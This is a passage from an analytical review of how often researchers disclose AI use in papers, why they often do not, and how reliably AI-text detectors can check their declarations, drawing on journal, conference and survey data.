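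Cokyasar found 98 declarations for 2025, 79 of them in Elsevier journals. At Elsevier, 7.0% of articles carried one, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, a large open-access publisher, and 1.4% at Wiley. The sampled articles from two chemistry publishers, the Royal Society of Chemistry and the American Chemical Society, had none. Without Elsevier, the overall rate falls to 1.3%. Cokyasar concludes that this rate depends largely on where publishers ask authors to declare AI use, and thinks this also explains why He and Bu found so few declarations, since their download links led mostly to open-access copies.

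Searches within medicine give similar rates. *Lexical Diffusion* found declarations of AI writing in 28 of the 633 research articles (4.4%) that *Ophthalmology Science* published between January 2024 and May 2026. In medical education, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found 51 declarations among 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%), nearly half of them in *BMC Medical Education*.

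Even with these caveats, AI use exceeds declared use, although the size of the gap is uncertain. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) avoids the ambiguity of α by counting papers. Gray counted articles containing at least two words that LLMs favour, then subtracted the number expected if growth had continued at its fastest rate before 2023. The excess was about 12% of articles in 2024, so He and Bu's 17% for early 2025 is plausible as a share of papers. Gray could find only 1,551 declarations among about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the Web of Science database, or one for every 160 or more articles estimated to have used AI. Part of this difference must come from declarations that the database search missed.

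Cokyasar's data provide a cruder check. The share of engineering abstracts with none of his 31 marker words fell from 67.0% before ChatGPT to 45.6% after it. If LLMs caused the change, they affected at least one abstract in five, while 1.7% of full texts from the same period contained a declaration of AI writing. The affected share would then be at least 12 times the declared share, which is well below 40 times but still large.

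### Answers on submission forms

The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required authors to say whether they used AI since August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2,257 of them, or 2.7%, and the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a later letter in *JAMA*, extends the count to October 2025 and more than 105,000 manuscripts. It reports an overall rate of 3.3%, rising to 5.97% by the end of the period.

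In April 2024, BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, began requiring authors to state whether they had used AI. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that authors declared AI use in 1,431 of the 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 journals by November, or 5.7%. Of the authors who declared AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing and only 15 mentioned code. Almost a third did not name the tool, which is among the most basic requirements of disclosure rules.

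Both teams suspect that authors under-report AI use. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study, told MedPage Today that he considers it "absolutely underreported". AlFayyad and colleagues point to surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their research. Comparing those figures with disclosure rates exaggerates the problem, because the surveys count researchers while disclosure rates count manuscripts. A researcher who used a chatbot on one of five papers would count as an AI user in a survey but could truthfully declare no AI use on the other four.

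It is fairer to ask AI users whether they have ever declared their use. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a survey in which 75 of 110 researchers who had used generative AI (68%) said they had not disclosed it. Some had no published paper to disclose it in, and many thought their use was too minor to mention. In the correspondence *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, the JAMA researchers also acknowledge that authors may disagree about what they should disclose.

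Authors who declare AI use on a submission form do not always disclose it in the published article. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* for the names of common LLMs and found that only 15 (0.2%) declared help with the writing. Authors submitting to the same journal declared AI use on the form for 4.1% of manuscripts.

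Several differences between the two counts explain part of that twentyfold drop. The articles date from January 2022 to March 2025, so many appeared before the journal had a rule. But even if all 15 came from the last fifteen months, the rate would be only about 0.5%, assuming the journal published at a steady pace. Manuscripts that declared AI use were also less likely to reach review. Wolfrath and colleagues left out declarations about code and figures, so their own acknowledgement that they used GPT-4o for both would not have counted. Some declarations made on the submission form probably also never appear in the published article.

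Wolfrath and colleagues ran a detector over the same articles and flagged 195, six of which had a declaration. By March 2025 the detector was flagging 11.3% of the month's articles. But it had flagged up to 2.2% in some months before ChatGPT was widely used, so a fair number of the 195 may be false positives, with no AI use to declare.

### Forms and text from the same submissions

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) can compare what authors declare about AI use with what they wrote, because it requires a declaration at submission and stores the text of abstracts and methods sections. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) analysed 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewers' comments from submissions to ten AACR journals between 2021 and 2024, using a detector from Pangram Labs.

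Submissions from before ChatGPT served as a baseline, since almost any text the detector flagged in them was a false positive. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%), 13 of 18,303 methods sections (0.07%) and 4 of 12,908 reviewers' comments (0.03%). The rates began rising in early 2023. In 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. False positives can hardly explain much of the rise because the baseline rates were so low, but the detector could not distinguish newly generated text from text that AI had translated or edited.

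The rate for abstracts ranged from 12% at one journal to 33% at another. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI-generated text. Editors were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts with such text before review, wherever the authors worked. Authors may rely on AI most in weaker papers, so the higher rejection rate does not necessarily mean that editors noticed the AI.

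AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. The number of comments flagged by the detector fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then began rising again. By Evanko and Di Natale's own counts this was a drop of 26%, though they report it as more than 50%. The detector flagged 348 comments in 2024, when the ban was already in place.

*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature*'s report that fewer than 25% of authors in the AACR study disclosed their use of AI. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, describes another AACR analysis, reported by *Science*, of 7,177 manuscripts. The detector flagged 36% of the abstracts, while authors declared AI use for 9% of the submissions. Nair dates the manuscripts to the first half of 2024, but AACR's own rate of flagged abstracts for that year was 23%, so the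 manuscripts may be more recent.

Dividing 9 by 36 suggests that a quarter of AI users declared their use. Among flagged papers, the share can be no higher than that, because the calculation assumes that every author who declared AI use also had a flagged abstract. In *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged text in only six of the 15 papers that declared AI use. If the proportion were the same at AACR, only about one in ten flagged papers would declare AI use.

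Some authors who did not declare AI use may have thought they were exempt. For abstracts submitted to its 2026 meeting, AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require disclosure when AI produces new text, but not when it revises or translates an author's own text. Authors who applied that distinction to the journals would have answered no even if a chatbot had rewritten every sentence, and the detector might still have flagged the result.

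AACR's figures also show why the ratio is a poor way to express the disclosure gap. The gap is wider at AACR, at 27 percentage points compared with about 17 in He and Bu's data. But the ratio is 4 to 1 at AACR and 40 to 1 in He and Bu's data, which makes AACR's gap look ten times smaller. When very few authors declare AI use, a few more or fewer declarations can double or halve the ratio while barely changing the number of undeclared papers.

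### Computer science conferences

Many computer scientists declare AI use in their papers. They publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) studied two large conferences. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, encouraged authors to put a statement about AI use in a separate section of the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found such a statement in 64% of submissions to its 2026 meeting (12,577 of 19,525). EMNLP, a conference on language processing, let authors declare AI use in the paper or on a submission checklist. Of the 3,216 papers it accepted in 2025, 40% had a declaration.

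These declarations are mostly about polishing text. Among the ICLR statements, 96.5% mention editing the paper and 16.1% mention writing or editing code, so about one in ten of all ICLR submissions declares AI help with code. That seems implausibly low for a field where most of the work is code, and an undetected mistake in code could change a result. Only 2.1% of the statements mention synthetic data, though this may simply be a rarer use.

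Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists about what authors ought to declare. The respondents rated 21 tasks from 1, no need to disclose, to 5, always necessary. Generating synthetic data rated highest, at 4.02, followed by developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Translating a paper scored 3.31 and writing or editing code 2.96. Editing for readability was near the bottom, in the range that Mohapatra and Pruthi label "rarely" necessary. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of the work. The respondents probably had stronger opinions on the subject than most, but their priorities are sensible, and almost the opposite of those reflected in the statements at both conferences.

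Among the respondents, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for the AI's output, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements do so. Almost half of the ICLR statements list what the authors did not use AI for, the detail respondents cared about least.

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It says that an LLM helped with rephrasing and grammar, that it had no part in the research ideas or data analysis, and that the authors take full responsibility. The statement is unusually complete, and a detector flagged it as AI-written. The 95 teams probably pasted in a text that would satisfy the rule instead of describing their own work, though they may all have used an LLM in exactly this way. The copies make up under 1% of the ICLR statements, but a search for exact copies would miss anyone who changed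 a word.

### How much depends on the way of asking

| Papers | Where authors declare | Share declaring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, submitted | Separate section of the paper | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted | Paper or checklist | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| AACR journals, 7,177 submissions of uncertain date | Question at submission | 9% | Nair |
| JAMA Network, submitted, rate by October 2025 | Question at submission | 6.0% | *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* |
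| BMJ Group, submitted in 2024 | Question at submission | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| Engineering, published by Elsevier in 2025 | Separate statement in the paper | 7.0% | Cokyasar |
| Engineering, published by others in 2025 | Varies | 1.3% | Cokyasar |
| Journals in all fields, published in early 2025 | Varies | 0.43% | He and Bu |
| *JAMA Network Open*, published 2022 to March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% | Wolfrath and colleagues |

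The engineering figures are the best evidence that the way publishers ask about AI use affects how often authors declare it, because they compare papers from one field and one year. Elsevier's authors, who have a designated place for the statement, declared AI use about five times as often as authors at other publishers. They may differ in other ways, and some publishers contributed few papers to the sample, but no other explanation for a fivefold difference is obvious.

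However, asking every author directly does not by itself produce high disclosure rates. The JAMA Network, BMJ Group and AACR all required authors to answer a question about AI use, and all got rates below 10%. ICLR only encouraged a statement, but its rate was 64% for papers submitted in autumn 2025, when the JAMA Network's was about 6%. Both groups of authors knew they were supposed to declare AI use, so something else must explain the tenfold difference.

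Heavier AI use in computer science cannot explain much of the difference in declaration rates. Gray found that by 2024 the use of LLM-favoured words had risen to 3.7 times its earlier level in engineering and 2.9 times in information and computer science. Engineers seem to use LLMs for writing at least as much as computer scientists do, yet only 3.7% of their articles declared it in 2025. Medical authors use LLMs too, and the detector flagged more than a third of abstracts at AACR.

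The remaining possible explanations are what authors expect to happen if they declare AI use and how easy the declaration is to write. At ICLR, statements about using AI to polish text had become routine and authors could copy stock wording, so omitting one might have drawn more attention than including it. Few authors tick yes on a medical journal's form, so those who do may stand out. The two conferences' rates also differ, but EMNLP's 40% covers accepted papers and ICLR's 64% covers all submissions, so comparing them gives little evidence on whether a separate section works better than a checklist. A journal could test the effect of format by showing half of its authors a yes-or-no question and the other half a list of specific uses, such as translation, code and data analysis, with a box beside each.

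## Why authors do not declare AI use

Authors may not declare AI use because they do not know what the journal requires, think their use was too minor to count, fear how editors and reviewers will react, or used AI in a way the journal forbids. A clearer form would help those who are unsure of the rules, but it would do little for those who fear the reaction and nothing for those who knowingly broke a ban. Surveys can separate these motives only roughly because they rely on people's own accounts of why they did not declare their use.

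### Confusion, and uses that seem too small

Confusion is the most widely reported problem. In OUP's survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about what to disclose, and Heaton reports that only 36% keep records of their AI use during research. A researcher who kept no records and first reads the rule when submitting may have to reconstruct a year of chatbot sessions from memory. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) adds that nearly half of journal authors in the survey do not fully disclose their AI use.

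Not knowing the rule cannot explain much of the failure to declare AI use at the medical journals that ask every author about it on the submission form. Some authors may not realise they are using AI. In a January 2026 article for The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman, who owns a company that edits and translates research papers, gives the example of Microsoft software that many universities provide and that has a built-in AI assistant.

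*Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* provides the most direct evidence on motives. It surveyed eating-disorder researchers, 75 of whom had used generative AI and not disclosed it. Of these, 60% said the use was too minor to disclose and 56% had not thought disclosure necessary. Far fewer were unsure how or where to disclose (19%), said that nobody required it (17%) or worried about how others would see it (16%). Respondents could give several reasons. The sample is small, and some may have said "too minor" to excuse a use they preferred not to mention. But the most common AI task in the survey was proofreading, which many journals exempt from disclosure, so many of these researchers were probably right that they did not need to disclose it.

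A larger survey, by Yusuf, Mouas and Al-khresheh (2025), covered 777 researchers. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, researchers may not declare AI use because they have judged their own use appropriate and because using AI has come to feel normal. Researchers don't usually declare that they used a search engine, and those who consult a chatbot every day may come to see it the same way.

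Authors' own rules for when to declare AI use can be badly wrong. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI when it speeds up a task he could have done himself. By that rule, a skilled programmer wouldn't declare AI-written analysis code but a weak writer would declare help with grammar, which is nearly the opposite of what a reviewer would want.

Under a July 2026 draft from the International Science Council (2026), researchers need not declare minor technical uses but should consider the cumulative effect of repeated ones, even when each seems trivial. The draft also covers decisions that AI influenced and a researcher later checked. These rules seem sensible, but authors cannot judge the cumulative effect of uses they did not record.

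### Fear and concealment

In the OUP survey, 44% of researchers worried that disclosing AI use would harm how others view their work, compared with 16% in the eating-disorder survey. OUP asked about a worry, which people can have and still declare, while the eating-disorder researchers were explaining why they had not declared. Staiman nevertheless ranks fear as the main reason for not declaring, based on conversations while training more than 30,000 researchers. His trainees are not a random sample, though people may admit things in conversation that they would not admit on a form. He also notices that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues'. Since a paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, one who is hostile to AI use may be enough to get it rejected.

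*Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) points out that journals require authors to declare AI use without explaining how they will weigh the declarations. An author who submits polished English with a declaration may fear a lower score, while one who submits important data in awkward English may expect the editor to wonder why she did not use AI.

He and Bu, quoted in Times Higher Education, also suggest that authors are cautious about declaring AI use because they fear bias in peer review and doubts about their originality. This is conjecture, since He and Bu studied papers rather than people. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejects the word "cautious". "I would describe it as a lie," he says in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. That seems right for an author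 who knows she must declare her use but ticks "no", though not for one who sincerely believes that her journal exempts editing. Glynn himself wants publishers to drop the exemption for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends.

*Secret Use of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes people who don't mention their AI use but would admit it if asked from people who would deny it even then. In principle, a question on a submission form would get the first group to declare their use, but the second group could still lie.

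Deliberately not disclosing AI use is common enough to matter. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports that in *Nature*'s 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but would be willing to. Many journals permit AI drafting, so some of these researchers were presumably hiding a permitted use. One of OUP's respondents is unsure what to disclose and therefore makes sure their AI use is "undetectable". Staiman's company receives a growing number of requests to remove the traces of AI from texts, and he thinks many researchers confuse using AI with plagiarism.

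None of these figures separately counts AI use that authors knew was forbidden, and people have little reason to admit to that in a survey. The closest evidence is about reviewers, some of whom evidently kept using AI after AACR banned it.

### What a declaration does to trust

The largest set of experiments suggests that authors are right to be afraid. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether people trust someone less after learning that he or she used AI, across tasks from communication to data analysis to art. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, according to Verdict. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the effect sizes:

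- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure.

Even people who often used AI themselves placed less trust in those who disclosed using it. Schilke and Reimann also found this penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a journal's disclosure requirement may not protect authors from it. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

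Studies of news give a similar result. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments, with over 4,000 participants, in which labeling a story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The label therefore did not help readers tell true stories from false ones.

For research abstracts, however, a declaration may raise trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers with some training in statistics or computer science, most of whom held or were pursuing a doctorate. Each reader evaluated abstracts of three machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT. Each abstract was the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small LLM), or one the LLM wrote from the body of the paper. The researchers told about half of the readers which kind they were reading and had the rest guess. All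 the readers then rated statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Abstract | Mean trust, readers who had to guess | Mean trust, readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The guessers were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce. Readers who knew the source gave higher trust ratings to both the edited and the human abstracts, so the gain seems to come from removing doubt about who wrote the text. Akpinar and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes readers look for signs of AI instead of judging the content. The readers' written comments support this, but their ratings support it less well. Average suspicion was between 1.3 and 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is below the midpoint, although the paper describes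 it as above.

The result should also be treated with caution because the significance tests on trust compare each average with zero, not the two groups with each other, and because there were only 33 guessers. The abstracts written by the LLM scored highest without labels and lowest with them. The differences are small, but if the reversal is real, it matters more to authors than the absolute scores do, because authors compete for a limited number of places. An author who declared that an LLM wrote her abstract would rank lower against her rivals even if nobody trusted her less.

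Schilke and Reimann found a penalty where Akpinar and colleagues found none, perhaps partly because the two teams measured trust in different things. Schilke and Reimann asked about the person who used AI, while Akpinar and colleagues asked about the text and the research. Rae, whom Akpinar and colleagues cite, found that labelling a text as AI-assisted left trust in the text unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified. The audiences also differed. All 69 readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study had used LLMs, and 39% fell into a group that strongly favoured disclosure. Many of them may therefore have taken a label as a sign of integrity.

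The abstract experiment was also unusual in that readers who saw no label had to guess how much AI was involved, so abstracts without a declaration drew suspicion too. At a medical journal where few authors declare anything, a declaration may raise a doubt that the editor did not have. There is too little data for even a best guess, but the experiments are compatible with declarations helping when readers already suspect AI use and hurting when they do not.

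Neither experiment showed a declaration to a reviewer who was deciding on a paper. Hadan and colleagues (2024) studied peer reviewers in human-computer interaction, but asked them to guess whether AI was involved. Akpinar and colleagues report that these reviewers guessed no better than chance and found a text less credible when they suspected AI. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts with a declaration were less likely to be sent for review, though those papers may have been weaker. A journal could test whether declarations affect reviewers' decisions by sending out the same manuscripts with and without one.

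### Authors who write in a second language

Any penalty for declaring AI help with writing falls more heavily on researchers who need that help to write fluent English, even when their data are as good as a native speaker's. The AACR figures suggest that such help is much more common outside English-speaking countries. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that declaring translation may reveal to reviewers that the author is not a native speaker, and so expose her to a prejudice unrelated to AI. According to Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, this risk is one reason Hosseini and colleagues came to favour voluntary disclosure of AI use in writing. Hosseini and colleagues also doubted that authors can always say which parts of a text came from the AI.

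*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* argues that authors can reduce the stigma by stating what the model did, since cleaning up one's own text is different from generating new text. It also argues that readers deserve a warning because no author can fully verify that an LLM's text is properly sourced. The abstract experiment somewhat supports the first claim, as readers trusted labelled AI-edited abstracts about as much as labelled human ones, though surgeons reviewing for medical journals may not.

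Not declaring AI use does not fully protect these authors either. One reader in the experiment thought a non-English speaker had written a human-written abstract, then decided that perhaps an LLM had. An author whose English is unusual can attract suspicion without having used AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that declaring AI use in advance can help an author whom a detector wrongly accuses of heavier use.

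One proposal is to hide declarations of language help from reviewers until the review is over. When a chatbot has only polished the text, this removes most of the unfairness with almost no downside. When it has translated the whole paper, the downside is greater, because a reviewer puzzled by an overconfident sentence would not know that a chatbot may have strengthened the claim. The editor would know, and could ask the author to check the passage against the original.

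### The author's choice

An author who knows that her use counts, and who cares only about her own interests, faces a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that someone exposes an undeclared use, F what she loses if that happens, and c the expected cost of declaring. She should declare if

p × F > c

Suppose, for illustration, that an accepted paper is worth 100 points to an author. Declaring AI use lowers her chance of acceptance from 30% to 28%, an expected loss of 2 points, and writing the declaration takes time worth half a point, so her total loss from declaring, c, is 2.5 points. If her undeclared use were exposed, she would lose 200 points through damage to her reputation and a possible retraction. At a 1% chance of exposure, her expected loss from not declaring is 2 points, so she does not declare. She would declare only if that chance rose above 1.25%.

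The journal can change her mind by doubling the penalty, which raises the expected loss from silence to 4 points. It can also persuade her that reviewers will not hold a declaration against her, which cuts c to half a point. The second remedy probably takes fewer resources, if authors believe the assurance. Demanding more paperwork has the opposite effect. Earp and colleagues oppose compulsory prompt logs for ordinary writing help partly because the logs burden careful users while dishonest users easily evade them. In the formula, this burden raises c only for authors who comply.

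If the journal forbids what she did, declaring it means certain rejection, and she loses all 30 points that the submission was worth. Declaring would be the better choice only if she thought her chance of being exposed was above 15%. No plausible redesign of the form will persuade her to declare, so a journal with a ban needs an independent way to find violations.

Vague wording also reduces F, since it gives an accused author an excuse. The formula omits conscience. Many authors declare AI use even when declaring it does not benefit them, and at most 36% of *Nature*'s mid-career respondents had neither hidden AI writing nor been willing to hide it. The formula also does not describe the eating-disorder researchers who thought their use too minor to declare, since they never made the comparison.

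### When silence becomes bad news

An economic argument called "unraveling" implies that authors should end up declaring AI use even without a penalty for not doing so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers.

In a hypothetical case, five authors have left 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their analysis to an AI without checking it, and their editor prefers less. If all five are silent, the editor assumes the average, 40%. The authors at 0% and 20% therefore benefit from proving their figures, and do so. The average among the silent is now 60%, so the author at 40% proves hers too, and then the one at 60%. Only the author at 80% remains silent, and the editor correctly takes her silence as a sign of heavy unchecked AI use.

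The argument holds only if authors can keep quiet but cannot lie, and can prove their figures with little or no effort. With AI declarations, the author at 80% can write "we checked all AI-generated code" as easily as the author at 0%. Once she does, the editor learns nothing from the sentence, so he goes back to assuming the average, and silence is no longer suspicious. Many ICLR authors listed tasks for which they had not used AI, apparently to stand out from heavier users. But anyone can paste in such a list, as the 95 identical ICLR statements showed, and readers cannot tell which lists are true.

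Unraveling also requires the editor to know that a silent author had something to reveal, which is impossible when the threshold for disclosure is as vague as "significant use". Two members of Earp's team have therefore argued that every submission should include a declaration, even if no AI was used. A false declaration is easier to punish than an ambiguous silence, though an author who is prepared to lie can still write "none".

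## Whether a declaration can be checked

An editor who doubts a declaration that no AI was used can run the paper through an AI-text detector or ask the author how she worked. He can also ignore the declaration and check the paper itself by looking up its references, rerunning its code or inspecting its data. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) argue in *SnapJudge* that nobody can verify or enforce honest disclosure without accurate detection. The best detectors are now good at recognising text that an LLM wrote from scratch, but such text is only a small part of what a declaration covers.

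### What a detector measures

A detector gives text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises as the text looks more like AI writing. It has no access to the author's drafts or chatbot account. Some detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, because LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others, including the commercial detector Pangram, are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI writing.

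An AI detector's score is easy to misread, and its meaning varies by product. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated". That could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. Originality.ai, which Wolfrath and colleagues ran on articles from *JAMA Network Open*, estimates the probability that more than 10% of an article is AI-generated, so a person could have written most of an article that scores 0.98.

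To turn a score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two possible errors in terms of the score s and the threshold τ:

false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = P(s < τ, given that an AI wrote the text)

Raising τ, the score at which a detector labels text as AI, lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it can tolerate and then set τ to match. A journal that could tolerate 0.1% might run the detector on 10,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and set τ at the tenth-highest score, so that the detector would label only ten of them as AI.

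The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on the text of mathematical proofs written by recent LLMs. Pangram's own labels caught 32% of the proofs, while a threshold that flagged 0.1% of human passages caught 66%. But a looser threshold can also produce more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero, another commercial detector, on essays written before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI.

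### How accurate detectors are

Commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on 1,992 human passages, from news stories to restaurant reviews, and its false positive rate was below 1% in every genre. Three tests from 2026 used text closer to what journals receive:

- Epoch AI, a research group, used 495 human passages, a third of them scientific, and AI passages that LLMs wrote from short prompts.
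- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 abstracts, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015, and had an LLM rewrite each one or write a new one from the article.
- Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them or write new ones.

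| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | AI-written text flagged | AI-edited human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 99% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | Over 99% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 97% | 64% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | GPTZero | 0% | 84% | 38% |
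| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 98% | 3% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | 1% | 96% | 3% |

Finding no false positives among 306 abstracts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The AACR's rate of 0.22%, from 18,467 abstracts, is a better guide for a journal.

Mathematics is harder for detectors, partly because extracting text from a PDF scrambles the formulas. Huang and colleagues instead trained a detector, SnapJudge, on images of the typeset passages. It detected 92% of the AI-written proofs with a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the problem seems to be current products rather than mathematical writing.

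Detectors often miss more AI text when somebody has tried to disguise it, so a clean result cannot confirm a declaration of "none".

### Edited text and second-language authors

Results for edited text range from 3% to 64% for the same company's detector. Karr and colleagues asked the LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, and counted every score of 0.5 or more. Saha and colleagues told the LLM to preserve the structure and meaning, and counted only an outright "AI" verdict, not a "mixed" one. Karr and colleagues describe their rewriting as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow, which is debatable, since Elsevier, for one, wants authors to declare substantive changes to sentence structure. But rates were also high in a third experiment. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues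 had ChatGPT polish human-written letters to a journal, and that detectors then flagged 75% to 85% of them.

Even a 3% error rate is hard to apply to a full paper. Detectors score long documents in windows of perhaps a few hundred words, so a journal must also decide how many flagged windows count. Suppose a polished paper has ten windows, each with a 3% chance of a wrong flag. If the errors are independent, a rule that acts on any flagged window would wrongly flag 26% of such papers, while a rule that requires more than half would wrongly flag about one in seven million. Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style may produce errors in many windows at once, in which case the majority rule would wrongly flag more papers than this calculation suggests.

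AI detectors used to be much more likely to wrongly flag the work of authors writing in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that this figure may not apply to current detectors. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) later found that GPTZero flagged none of 72 human-written abstracts, half of them by authors in countries where English is not a main language.

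Non-native authors were again at a disadvantage when LLMs polished the same abstracts. GPTZero labelled 25% of the polished versions by non-native authors as entirely AI-written, and 11% of those by native authors. These percentages represent only 18 and eight texts, and Pratama inferred who was a native speaker from where the authors worked. Still, non-native authors probably use AI for polishing more often, so even an unbiased detector would flag more of them.

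Human editing can also change a detector's result. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing. The edits made some detectors more likely to classify a document as AI-written and others less likely. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of the 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Park and colleagues tested only freely available detectors and applied the same cut-off to all of them, so the worst rates may partly reflect a bad cut-off. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

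### Evidence about a journal and evidence about an author

The AACR's figures show what a low false positive rate means in practice. In 2024 its detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts, which leaves about 9,200. If authors wrote all of those without AI, the expected number of wrong flags in a year is

9,200 × 0.0022 ≈ 20

Fewer than 1% of the flags would then be wrong, but only because AI use is common. In general, the chance that a flagged text involved AI is

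P(AI | flag) = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of texts that involved AI, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. Suppose that only 1% of 12,000 abstracts involved AI and the detector caught all 120. It would also flag about 26 of the 11,880 human-written ones, so 18% of its flags would be wrong.

Twenty mistakes would change an estimate of AI use across the whole publisher by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the publisher can subtract them, but they matter a great deal to the 20 authors wrongly flagged. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes, though it would miss more AI text. Only seven of the AACR's 18,467 early abstracts scored 0.9 or more, and at that rate the publisher would wrongly flag three or four authors a year.

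The main danger is probably that detectors will flag text in which AI was used only for editing that the rules exempt. If this were true of one in ten of the AACR's flagged abstracts, about 275 authors would come under suspicion without having broken a rule. Saha and colleagues conclude for this reason that a rule allowing reviewers to use LLMs only for polishing is unenforceable. They calculate that an error rate of 3% could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews.

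The accused author also has little specific evidence to dispute. A plagiarism checker can show the passage she supposedly copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector returns only a label and a probability, which nobody can check against other evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend also looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation. A flag is a good reason to ask for these, but it does not by itself justify the penalties some venues now impose.

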